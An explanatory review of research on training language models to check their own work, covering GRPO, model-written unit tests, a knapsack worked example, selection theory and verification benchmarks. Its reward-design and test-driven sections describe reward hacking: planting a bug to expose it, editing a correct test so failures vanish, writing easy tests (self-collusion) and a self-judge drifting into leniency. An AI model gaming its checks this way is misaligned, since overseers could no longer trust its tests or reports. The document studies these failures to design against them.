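# Training language models to seek and test for their own errors

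## What it means for a model to test its own answer

In self-verification, a language model checks its own answer. For example, it can look for an input that breaks a program it wrote, or for a step in its proof that does not follow. This is useful because errors the model catches never reach anyone else. But the same model produces both the answer and the check. If it misread the problem while writing a program, it may misread it the same way while writing the test, and the test will then accept a wrong program. Training can make a model look harder for errors, but this helps only if it rewards checks that are correct and expose real errors.

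### Training against an automatic check

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example that such a model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Post-training turns this raw model into a useful one. Lambert divides it into three kinds: imitation of example answers, tuning towards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

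In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When the aim is to please people, the score usually comes from a second model that predicts human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the name, gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise, then subtracted a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Its training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions that a short program could check the model had followed. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method the dominant way to post-train reasoning models.

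This training depends on an answer key, meaning whatever supplies the result that counts as correct. For the sum of the primes below 20, the key is 77. For a program, the key is usually a set of unit tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output. Lambert gives the example of a Fibonacci function with three tests, whose expected outputs are 0 at position 0, 1 at position 1, and 55 at position 10. A program that only looked up those three values would receive the full reward. The quality of the tests therefore matters even in ordinary training, where the model isn't asked to write them.

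The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt earns credit according to how far its reward lies above the group's average. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the simplest form of the credit is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, eight attempts with two right answers have an average reward of 0.25. Each attempt's credit is its reward minus that average, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every word in the attempts with positive credit and lowers it in the others, within limits on how far one update may go. Because every word in an attempt gets the same credit, a wrong solution with nine good lines and one bad one is penalized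 on all ten, and the reward doesn't identify the bad line.

GRPO in its original form also divides the credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A lone success among eight attempts then gets a credit of about 2.6, while each success in a group that splits four to four gets 1.0. Without the division, the figures are 0.875 and 0.5. Lambert describes the choice as a trade-off. The division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, so some researchers drop it. But a question that only one attempt in eight solves may be the one most worth learning from. With or without the division, if all attempts in a group get the same reward, each gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from them. This matters for self-verification because a model that never writes a useful test gets no signal from a reward for useful tests.

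### A verdict, a fault report and a test

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) contains a small example that can illustrate all three forms of self-verification. A program has to fill a knapsack with the most valuable load it can without exceeding a weight limit. It repeatedly takes the item with the most value per kilogram that still fits. One item weighs 7 kg and is worth $8, and three others each weigh 3 kg and are worth $3. With a limit of 9 kg, the program takes the $8 item, has no room for another, and returns 8. The right answer is 9, from taking the three smaller items.

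A model that checks this program might produce a verdict, which is a bare judgment or score, such as "the program is wrong." It might write a fault report, which is an account of what is wrong and where, such as "the program commits to the densest item without considering what the leftover space can hold." Or it might write a test that a computer can run, such as one that sets the limit to 9 and expects a result of 9.

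A verdict and a fault report differ in how much they tell a reader, and even more in how easily training can reward them. Scoring a verdict requires only a label. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model a problem and one of its own answers, then reward it when its verdict matches the label from the answer key. But when half the answers are right, random guessing earns the reward half the time, and the model can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. A fault report carries much more information, but no simple program can decide whether its prose names the true flaw. Scoring it requires a person, another model, or an indirect sign, such as whether a repair based on the report succeeds.

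If a test is runnable, a computer can do the scoring by running it. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one model as both solver and test writer. The solver writes programs. The test writer reads the problem and a candidate program, then writes an input and the output a correct program should return. During training, the computer can also run each test against a reference solution, a program known to be correct. Xu and colleagues want each test to be sound, meaning that its expected output is right and the reference solution passes, and discriminating, meaning that a given wrong program fails it while a correct one passes.

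Four tests of the knapsack program show how these properties come apart.

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | What the test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 9, expect 9 | returns 9, passes | returns 8, fails | sound and discriminating |
| Limit 9, expect 10 | returns 9, fails | returns 8, fails | unsound |
| Limit 10, expect 11 | returns 11, passes | returns 11, passes | sound, exposes nothing |
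| Limit 9, expect 8 | returns 9, fails | returns 8, passes | unsound, a shared mistake |

With a limit of 10, the program's method happens to work. After the 7 kg item there is room for one small item, and the resulting 11 dollars is the best possible load. A test writer could produce any number of correct tests like this one without exposing the fault. The test that expects 8 is worse. Its input exposes the fault, but its writer worked out the expected output by the same densest-first reasoning that the program uses. The result is a false pass, meaning that a check accepts a wrong answer, and the test is wrongly taken as evidence that the program works.

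Without the column for the correct program, the table shows only that the faulty program fails the first two tests and passes the last two. Those results don't distinguish the good test from the unsound one, or the harmless test from the shared mistake. A reward for making the solver's program fail would be as high for "expect 10" as for "expect 9", and a reward for tests that the solver's program passes would encourage "expect 8". A reference solution distinguishes all four tests, which is why so many training set-ups include one, but a model doesn't have one when it works on a problem that nobody has solved yet.

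Studies differ in how much the model must supply. Sinha and colleagues require only the input. They define a counterexample as an input that obeys the problem's constraints and on which the faulty program and a correct program give different outputs. A script checks the constraints, and a correct program, which the model normally does not see, supplies the right output, so "limit 9" counts as a success even if the model would have predicted 8 as the answer. Xu and colleagues also require the expected output, which is harder to supply and closer to what a programmer needs from a test when no correct program is available.

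### Finding an error and repairing it

A counterexample proves that the knapsack program is wrong but doesn't show how to fix it. The fix requires a different method that compares whole combinations of items. A model may also produce a correct program without finding the error, by discarding its first attempt and starting again. A rise in final accuracy after "self-correction" could therefore come from better detection, better repair, or just another attempt.

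A failed test also doesn't show whether the code or the test is wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes tests, then code, and may revise either after a failure, whereas earlier systems treated the tests as fixed. If the knapsack test is wrongly written as "limit 9, expect 10", a model that trusts it will keep altering a correct program until it returns an impossible load. But a model that is allowed to edit tests can also make a failure disappear by changing a correct "expect 9" to "expect 8".

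Sinha and colleagues argue that models repair their own code badly because they struggle with finding mistakes more than fixing them. They cite their own benchmark, on which the best models of early 2025 could find an input that made the program fail for fewer than one in ten faulty programs.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) argued in the lecture *Science* that a genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it, and that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory if one looks for them. "Limit 10, expect 11" is one of these easy confirmations. A single real counterexample refutes a general claim, such as that a program works on every valid input. But Popper also recognized that an observation that seems to contradict a theory may itself be the product of bias or faulty measurement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains.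 An unsound test creates the same problem in code.

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used model-written tests to choose among programs without a reference solution. One model wrote many programs for a problem and, separately, many tests. The method ran every program on every test and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. It scored each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they passed, then returned a program from the top group. For example, two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, which beats a single program that passes four. On HumanEval's 164 short Python problems, this raised the share solved with one submitted program from 47.0% to 65.8% for the strongest model. On the much harder CodeContests problems, the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%.

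The method assumes, as its inventors stated, that wrong programs differ from one another and so rarely agree by chance. This assumption fails when programs share a mistake. Suppose seven of ten knapsack programs wrongly take the densest item first and three are correct. Of ten tests, both groups pass two, only the correct programs pass four, and only the faulty programs pass the other four, whose expected values are wrong. Each group passes six tests, but the faulty group wins because it has more programs, scoring 7 × 6 = 42 against 3 × 6 = 18. Researchers still build on the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts it to throw out bad tests when no correct program is available.

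In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and write feedback on it, and then answer again. The feedback prompts combined two of the forms above; one asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, what the problems were. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop, so that the model never revised a right answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Part of that gain doesn't depend on the model's insight, since retrying a question already marked wrong can't lower the score. The GPT-4 runs covered 200 questions, so the drop over two rounds amounts to 13 answers. But accuracy also dropped for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and Huang and colleagues attributed the drops to the models'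 inability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

They also compared mutual criticism with a majority vote over the same number of responses, a baseline that any method of self-checking should beat. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other over two rounds, producing nine responses in all, answered 83.0% of the same mathematics problems correctly. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

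The models in this earlier work are long out of date. By 2025, Silver, Sun and colleagues had found, in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, that a range of open-weight models corrected errors within a single response, without outside help. However, the researchers had planted those errors in the models' reasoning. A planted error is easier to correct than one that comes from the model's own misunderstanding, because that misunderstanding may still affect the model when it checks its answer.

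Several kinds of evidence bear on whether training can close that gap. Theorists work out which rewards, if any, could favour good checks when the solver and the test writer share blind spots. Measurements of models without special training provide a baseline. In controlled experiments, researchers reward a model for a runnable test, a verdict or a fault report, and compare the outcome with ordinary training to see whether the reward caused the change. These experiments usually use problems that come with an answer key. Other experiments examine what a model learns when the reward or the check is itself wrong. Studies of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, record how often self-written checks catch real errors when there is no answer key.

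## Theory: why finding one's own errors is hard to reward

Suppose a model has written 16 programs for one problem and a batch of tests for them, and there is no reference solution. The simplest way to use the tests is to run every program on every test and submit the program that passes the most. Xu and colleagues derived a condition under which this rule picks a correct program. The condition depends on how often the tests are wrong and how often they expose a fault. The same two rates help explain why rewards for self-testing go wrong.

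### How many tests it takes

The soundness error, α, is the chance that a correct program fails a test from the batch, which happens only when the test's expected output is wrong. The counterexample rate, δ, is the chance that a test passes the correct program and fails a given wrong one. If a test has input $I$ and expected output $O$, and $C^*$ and $C$ are the correct and the wrong program, then

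$$\alpha = \Pr[C^*(I) \neq O], \qquad \delta(C) = \Pr[C^*(I) = O \text{ and } C(I) \neq O].$$

When the candidates include several wrong programs, δ is the lowest of their rates, that of the program hardest to expose. Of the knapsack tests, "limit 9, expect 9" counts towards δ, "limit 9, expect 10" and "limit 9, expect 8" count towards α, and "limit 10, expect 11" counts towards neither.

Take $N$ candidates, at least one of them correct, and $K$ independent tests, with δ larger than α. The chance that the rule picks a wrong program is then at most

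$$(N-1)\exp\left(-\frac{K(\delta-\alpha)^2}{2}\right).$$

The proof tracks the lead of one correct program over one wrong program. A test adds 1 to the lead if only the correct program passes, subtracts 1 if only the wrong program passes, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A test that only the wrong program passes must be unsound, so each test adds at least $\delta-\alpha$ on average, and the expected lead after $K$ tests is at least $K(\delta-\alpha)$. The wrong program can tie or overtake the correct one only if the lead falls at least $K(\delta-\alpha)$ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its average, puts the probability of this at no more than $\exp(-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2)$. Summing this probability over the wrong programs, of which there are at most $N-1$, gives the bound.

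With 16 programs, 16 tests and a margin δ − α of 0.2, the formula gives a bound of about 10.9, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. With 400 tests, the bound is about 0.005. Bringing it down to 5% takes about 285 tests at a margin of 0.2 and about 1,140 at a margin of 0.1. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tests needed, so better tests that widen the margin can replace many additional ones.

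The method can work even when the bound guarantees nothing useful. Suppose one program is correct and another is wrong, 30% of tests expose the wrong one, and 10% are unsound tests that only the wrong one passes. After 16 tests, the formula allows an error rate of up to 73%, but a direct calculation gives 13%, even counting ties as errors. In one of their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used 16 tests for 16 programs, and selection still helped the models they had trained.

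The assumption of independence is more worrying. Chen and colleagues made a similar one for CodeT, which treats programs and tests as independent samples from the model. But if a model has misread the problem, its 16 tests are closer to one test copied 16 times. This can be hard to see in an average, because an α of 0.1 over ten problems could mean that a tenth of the tests are wrong on every problem, which more tests can overcome. It could also mean that every test is wrong on one problem and none are wrong on the other nine, in which case adding tests won't help with that problem.

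### When more tests make things worse

The correct program fails a test that contains a shared mistake, such as "limit 9, expect 8", so the test adds to α. It can never add to δ, which counts only tests that the correct program passes. Xu and colleagues' proof treats every unsound test as being as harmful as this one, but both programs fail "limit 9, expect 10", so that test favors neither.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two cases. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a test is sound, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a sound test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes an unsound one. They proved that, as the number of tests grows, the correct program's chance of outscoring the wrong one approaches 1 if and only if μ is positive, where

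$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}.$$

The first term is δ for that wrong program. The second is the rate of shared mistakes, which is only part of α. So α can exceed δ without making the selection fail, as long as most unsound tests fail every program. But when shared mistakes outnumber real counterexamples, each extra test makes the wrong choice more likely. If we swap the rates in the earlier example, so that 10% of tests expose the wrong program and 30% favour it, the correct program comes out ahead about 6% of the time after 16 tests and practically never after 400.

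The distinction matters in a simulation from *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which was based on programs and tests that CodeGen, an early code model, wrote for short Python problems. In it, 30% of the tests were sound, and a wrong program passed 40% of the sound tests and 10% of the unsound ones. α is therefore 0.7 and δ is only 0.18, so Xu and colleagues' bound doesn't apply. But shared mistakes make up only 0.07, μ is positive, and counting the tests each program passes works if there are enough tests.

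But the 10% is an average over wrong programs, and a program based on the same misreading as the unsound tests may pass far more of them. With these figures, a wrong program that passes more than about 26% of the unsound tests will beat the correct one.

Extra candidates can also reduce accuracy. In *B4*, Chen and colleagues proved that if the number of wrong programs grows while the tests stay the same, the accuracy of counting passes falls towards zero, because each new wrong program might score well by luck. Xu and colleagues avoid this by writing new tests for each new candidate. With one test per candidate and a margin that stays at 0.2, their bound peaks at about 18 near 50 candidates and falls to 0.13 at 400. But the margin probably won't stay at 0.2, because a larger sample is likely to include a wrong program that is harder to expose. CodeT's rule favours large groups of programs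 that behave alike, so more samples drive its error to zero if correct programs are common enough, but to one if they are too rare.

Some mistakes shared by a program and its tests come from the task description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that revises its program and tests after each run. The paper splits the true reward into two parts. Running the code reveals the first part, whether the program and tests agree, but not the second, whether both match what the person who set the task meant. More runs reduce only the losses from the first part. If a knapsack task doesn't specify whether an item can go in twice, the program and tests may agree on the wrong reading. The proof assumes an idealised model that tries each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, but the limit is plausible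 without this assumption, since running code can't reveal an unstated intention.

### Rewards that almost never arrive

With a reference solution at hand, the obvious reward is 1 for a test that is both sound and discriminating and 0 for any other. But an untrained test writer may almost never earn it, and GRPO needs groups that contain both successes and failures. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a usable group is

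$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8.$$

| Success rate of one attempt | Chance that a group of 8 is usable |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls this probability a problem's learnability and proposes using it to choose training problems. When $p$ is small, learnability is roughly the group size times $p$ (*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). According to the analysis in *DRIFT* (2026), at least 80% of groups are usable only if the success rate is between about 18% and 82%.

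A reward that requires two things at once easily falls outside that range. Suppose 20% of a model's tests are sound, and 5% of those sound tests expose the fault. The success rate is then 1%, and about 92% of groups are wasted. If the reward required only soundness, the success rate would be 20% and 83% of groups would be usable. This is why Xu and colleagues train for soundness before they ask for counterexamples.

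Larger groups also help, but at a 1% success rate it takes about 160 attempts per problem to make 80% of groups usable. Another remedy is to make the task temporarily easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with almost no successes a dead zone, and its method starts the model's attempts partway through a known solution. The equivalent for a test writer would be a hint about where the bug is, but someone would have to know the location in advance.

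A rare success may also be luck. As *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out, the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation gives a lone success its extra-large credit even if the model reached it by chance. A model can write a successful test by chance. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer, a guessed expected output is right about half the time, and an arbitrary input will break some programs.

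Verdicts have the opposite problem. When guessing earns the reward half the time, 99% of groups are usable from the start of training, but at first most of the rewards go to lucky guesses.

A good success rate also doesn't last. As the solver improves, its remaining errors become harder to expose, so counterexamples become rare again unless the test writer improves as quickly. A reward for soundness gives less training signal as the tests improve, because once nearly every test is sound, nearly every group contains only successes.

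### What each reward pays for

Suppose one model writes a program and then a test for it, and receives a single reward for both. The table shows what the model would receive under each of four simple reward rules.

| What the model writes | Reward if the program passes | Reward if the program fails | Reward if the test is sound | Reward if the test is sound and the program fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
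| Correct program, easy sound test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct program, unsound test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed program, easy sound test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed program, shared mistake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed program, real counterexample | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If passing tests is rewarded, a flawed program with a weak test gets the same reward as a correct program, and weak tests are the easiest kind to write. If failing tests is rewarded, unsound tests and flawed programs are rewarded too. If only the test's soundness is rewarded, "limit 10, expect 11" gets the same reward as any counterexample, and a test with an empty knapsack is more likely to be rewarded because it is harder to get wrong.

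The reward in the last column seems right for training the test alone, but it doesn't work for training the program and test together because it gives no points for a correct program. Adding 1 point for a correct program isn't enough, since a correct program with an easy test would then score 1, the same as a flawed program with a counterexample. On a hard problem, planting a bug and exposing it is far easier than writing a correct program. GRPO credits the whole attempt, so it would reinforce the line that plants the bug as much as the test that reveals it.

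One remedy is to make the program and the test separate attempts with separate rewards. The program is rewarded according to the answer key, and the test writer is given a fixed program to test. This requires extra attempts, and it works only if the model's own tests don't also determine the program's reward. If they do, the model can learn to write easy tests, because the program's high reward makes up for the penalty on weak testing. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-collusion. Hiding the program from the test writer prevents it but leads to generic tests. A test writer that can't see the densest-first rule is unlikely to try a case where leftover space matters. *Code-A1* instead trains two models with opposed rewards, one for passing tests and the other for writing valid tests that the program fails.

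Using a separate test writer means training a second model and keeping the two in balance. If the test writer is too weak, flawed programs earn high rewards, and if it is too strong, every program fails and the solver's groups become useless. *Code-A1* therefore stores tests that earlier programs failed and mixes them into the solver's reward. The two models can also share mistakes, particularly when both start from the same checkpoint, as in *Code-A1*. *Code-A1* guards against this with a reference solution, which also repairs tests. If the test writer proposes "limit 9, expect 8", *Code-A1* keeps the input and replaces the 8 with the reference solution's 9.

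Using the same model to answer and to check is even riskier when the check is a judgement rather than a test that can be run. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) explain that with a fixed outside judge, a model can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge scores more highly. When the model is its own judge, it can also raise the reward by becoming more lenient, and the training objective does not distinguish between the two. The model may also overrate the answers it produces most easily. Dash and colleagues saw the judge collapse into leniency during training. They counter this with labelled examples for the judge and a penalty for approving parts of failed answers, so someone has to supply reliable labels.

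Relying on a reference solution limits training to problems that somebody has already solved. Xu and colleagues started with 25,433 programming problems. Only 10,605 had at least 50 tests, and only 6,318 of those had a program that passed them all. A reference solution also doesn't prevent trivial tests unless the reward requires a wrong program to fail them.

In their work on co-evolving a coder and a tester, Wang and colleagues use trusted tests to sort the solver's programs into right and wrong. If every right program passes a new test, the test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any right program fails, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes. With three right programs and five wrong ones, a sound test that catches four wrong programs scores 4, and a test that every program passes or every program fails scores 0. A test that expects the mistaken answer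 shared by all five wrong programs scores −5. This penalises the most harmful tests most heavily, but it requires a supply of trusted tests. If those tests label a wrong program as right, a good test that fails that program can be penalised instead of rewarded. The method also needs at least one right program in the sample, because otherwise it can't distinguish a counterexample from an unsound test.

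To discourage planted bugs, the test writer can work on programs that the solver wrote earlier for a reward that didn't depend on any new test. Xu and colleagues keep a rolling store of such programs from recent training steps. The programs have to be recent because a test writer that practises on old errors may miss current ones. This method also requires programs already known to be wrong, and it offers no practice on faults that the solver never produced.

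### Whether checking is easier than solving

All these schemes rest on the hope that a model can check answers it couldn't reliably produce. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this hope into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. It is the improvement in average quality when a verifier's scores filter or reweight a model's answers:

$$\text{gap} = J(\text{answers after filtering}) - J(\text{answers before filtering}),$$

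where $J$ is the average score, such as the share of correct answers. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and its self-check accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 57% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is 17 points. A self-check that accepts 90% of both has a gap of zero, although it approves nine right answers out of ten.

The usual argument for a positive gap is that solving a problem takes more search than checking a solution. Anyone who can check a sudoku grid could in principle solve the puzzle by trying grids until one passes, but that takes far more computation than checking a single grid. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) links this to the P versus NP question, which asks whether such a search can always be avoided. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that finding a chain of valid reasoning steps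 is harder than confirming that each step follows.

These arguments assume a reliable checker, which a language model may not be. Song and colleagues tested 4-by-4 sudoku on base models from before 2025. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, so filtering roughly tripled its accuracy. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, even though checking a grid takes only a few simple rules. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that doesn't know a fact has nothing to check it against.

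Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise the right answer before they could produce it. This seems to contradict the trivia result, but their test supplied the right answer and a wrong alternative. In Song and colleagues' set-up, which is the relevant one for self-verification, each model filtered its own answers, and a filter can't select an answer that the model never gives.

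Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts after the models had learned them. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training sentences had not included any statement that the old answer was now wrong. This suggests that practice at producing right answers doesn't by itself teach a model to reject wrong ones.

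A stronger model isn't automatically better at finding its own errors either. Song and colleagues found that the gap widened with a stronger verifier and narrowed with a stronger solver, whose mistakes were harder to detect. In self-verification, the same model is both solver and verifier, so both change together. In their mathematics experiments, larger models removed a greater share of their remaining errors with some checking methods. But when models trained on their own filtered answers, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance that at least one of many attempts was right also fell, possibly because the models couldn't recognise correct answers that they rarely gave.

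Writing a test differs from judging an answer because the test writer has to produce something. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that applying a standard to a given answer is recognition, while writing the standard is generation, so the usual advantage of checking may not carry over. Wang and colleagues, in their work on co-evolution, reply in effect that a test needs the right output for only one input, which is often much easier to find than a general method. Which point applies depends on the fault. If a fault appears with four items and a limit of 9, anyone can work out the best load by hand. If it appears only with thousands of items, finding the expected output may be as hard as solving the problem.

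A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but finding one requires a search that may have no clear end. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it computes the intended function. If a test writer finds no counterexample, the program may be correct, or the test writer may have searched in the wrong places.

The Qwen Team (2026) go further in *The Verification Horizon*, arguing that for coding agents, producing a plausible solution is now easier than checking it reliably, the reverse of the old intuition. They reason that people can't fully state what they want until they see a result that violates it, so every test only approximates what they want, and a solver learns during training to exploit the difference. This argument is more convincing for open-ended software, where much of the intention is unwritten, than for a problem like knapsack, where the problem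 statement determines the right answer for every input.

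## What models can find without being trained for it

In early 2025, language models were much worse at finding inputs that make incorrect programs fail than their skill at writing correct programs would suggest. By October 2026, the best models could find such inputs for most of the incorrect programs that researchers gave them. These researchers did not train the models to look for faults, but AI companies rarely disclose everything their training covers, so part of the improvement may come from companies training models to do this.

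### Breaking programs that somebody else wrote

Sinha and colleagues built their benchmark, REFUTE, from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. They started with 647 problems from January 2024 to January 2025 and dropped those that needed special grading or were too easy, which left 403, each with one wrong program. To find programs that almost any input would break, they had a model write a random input generator from the problem statement alone and ran it for up to a minute. They removed the 58 programs it broke and another 21 with bugs that contestants had planted as bait for rivals, which left 324.

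Each model read the problem and the wrong program, then wrote a script that printed an input meant to make the program fail. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, broke 8.6% of the programs with plain instructions and 8.9% with three worked examples. It did no better when it could also run code up to ten times before answering. Showing it the correct program raised its score only to 9.3%, about two more programs. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, dropped from 5.8% to 4.6% when it saw the correct program.

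Sinha and colleagues compared these figures with o3-mini's contest rating, which implied that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems. The comparison is indirect because they calculated the 48.7% from the rating instead of running the model. They also selected programs that were hard to break without selecting problems that were equally hard to solve. The small benefit from reading the correct program is better evidence that breaking programs was a separate difficulty from solving problems, because a model given the solution no longer has to solve the problem.

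The correct program helped more when a computer could run it. In one condition, the model wrote a random input generator and a slow but simple solution, and the computer searched for an input for which that solution and the wrong program gave different outputs. On average, 35% of these searches produced a false counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the model's simple solution was wrong. When the researchers replaced the model's solution with the correct program, the success rate of DeepSeek-V3, a model without special reasoning training, rose from 4.0% to 15.1%.

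*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese programming site whose users can try to break programs that have passed every standard test. The hard part of its benchmark, UOJ-Bench, has 1,046 programs that users broke this way. By its count, only 42 of REFUTE's programs had faults that well hidden. In June 2026, every model it tested broke fewer than half of the hard programs in one attempt. In October, *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on the same programs. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% in one attempt without running any code, and the highest score was 77%.

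Reasoning before answering accounts for much of this ability. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had models try to break programs that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed the official ones. Each model worked in an agent that could run the target program and revise a failed attack up to five times. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of the programs with reasoning switched on and 24% with it off.

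| Wrong programs | Published | Best success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTE (324) | February 2025 | 9% | one script, or an agent that can run code |
| CodeHacker targets | February 2026 | 65% | an agent with up to five revisions |
| UOJ-Bench, hard part (1,046) | June 2026 | under 50% | one |
| UOJ-Bench, hard part, other models | October 2026 | 77% | one |
| USACO-Judge, hard part (420) | October 2026 | 92% | one |

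The rows measure different things. REFUTE contains only programs that return wrong answers, while UOJ-Bench also includes programs that are too slow, which a very large input may be enough to expose. The Universal Online Judge also publishes its users' successful attacks, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. Models are less likely to remember material from USACO-Judge, which Deng and colleagues built from American contests held in 2026, but many of its wrong programs fail most of the official tests and are easier to break. Even so, differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain a rise from 9% to 77%, since the UOJ-Bench programs had all survived tests that experts wrote to catch them.

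Repeated attempts raise the figures further. Xu, Zhou and colleagues gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B up to 20,000 tries per program on a sample of the hard set, and the success rate passed 90%. They also ran it on 5,060 programs that had full scores and no known fault, and it found errors in more than 10%. This sample favored problems on which users had often broken programs, so the rate among all full-score programs is probably lower. In each case, they used a reference solution to identify the successful input. Without one, the model would have thousands of candidate inputs and would still need to work out the right output for each.

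### Errors in research papers

Economists at the University of Zurich found an even steeper rise in a different kind of work. Between January and April 2026, a project there used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, too many for people to review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces a catalogue of research errors called CRED and a benchmark based on it, to test which models can check such papers. For example, a paper might report a significant effect of 15 percentage points, estimated from census data with a particular regression method. Any of those claims could be false, and a good verifier should report the ones that are.

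The main measure is recall, the share of known errors that a verifier detects. The best models of February 2026 had a recall of about 83%, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold over the past year.

The 99% applies to papers with a single known error. Recall was lower when a paper contained several, which matters because careless authors usually make more than one mistake. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to use for deciding when a person could skip the review.

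High recall is easier to achieve if false alarms aren't penalized. A verifier that lists fifty doubts about every paper will probably include the real error, but the author then has to investigate the other forty-nine. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, accounts for these false alarms. To measure it, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the errors reported by Codex 5.5, the model with the best recall when they made the choice. There is therefore no precision figure for the model that reached 99% recall.

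The contrast with REFUTE is also due to differences between the tasks. A verifier of papers writes a report describing the fault, while a model on REFUTE has to construct an input that triggers it, which can take a long search even after the model has found the flawed step. CRED also defines the kinds of error that count, whereas a programmer looking for a bug has no such list.

A model is also less likely to share the mistakes in a paper it didn't write. A benchmark can only include errors its makers know about, so it can't count a mistake the models miss if its makers missed it too.

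### Revising an answer with and without directions

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could improve their own answers. The researchers collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met each criterion. In one condition, the model could revise its answer over five turns or stop early, without being told what was wrong. In the other, the researchers told it after each turn which criteria it had missed.

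Without directions, the models barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 31.3%, but gained only 1.8 points over the five turns. GPT-5 scored 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. With directions, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from about 19% to 98.4%, and most of the large models passed 90%.

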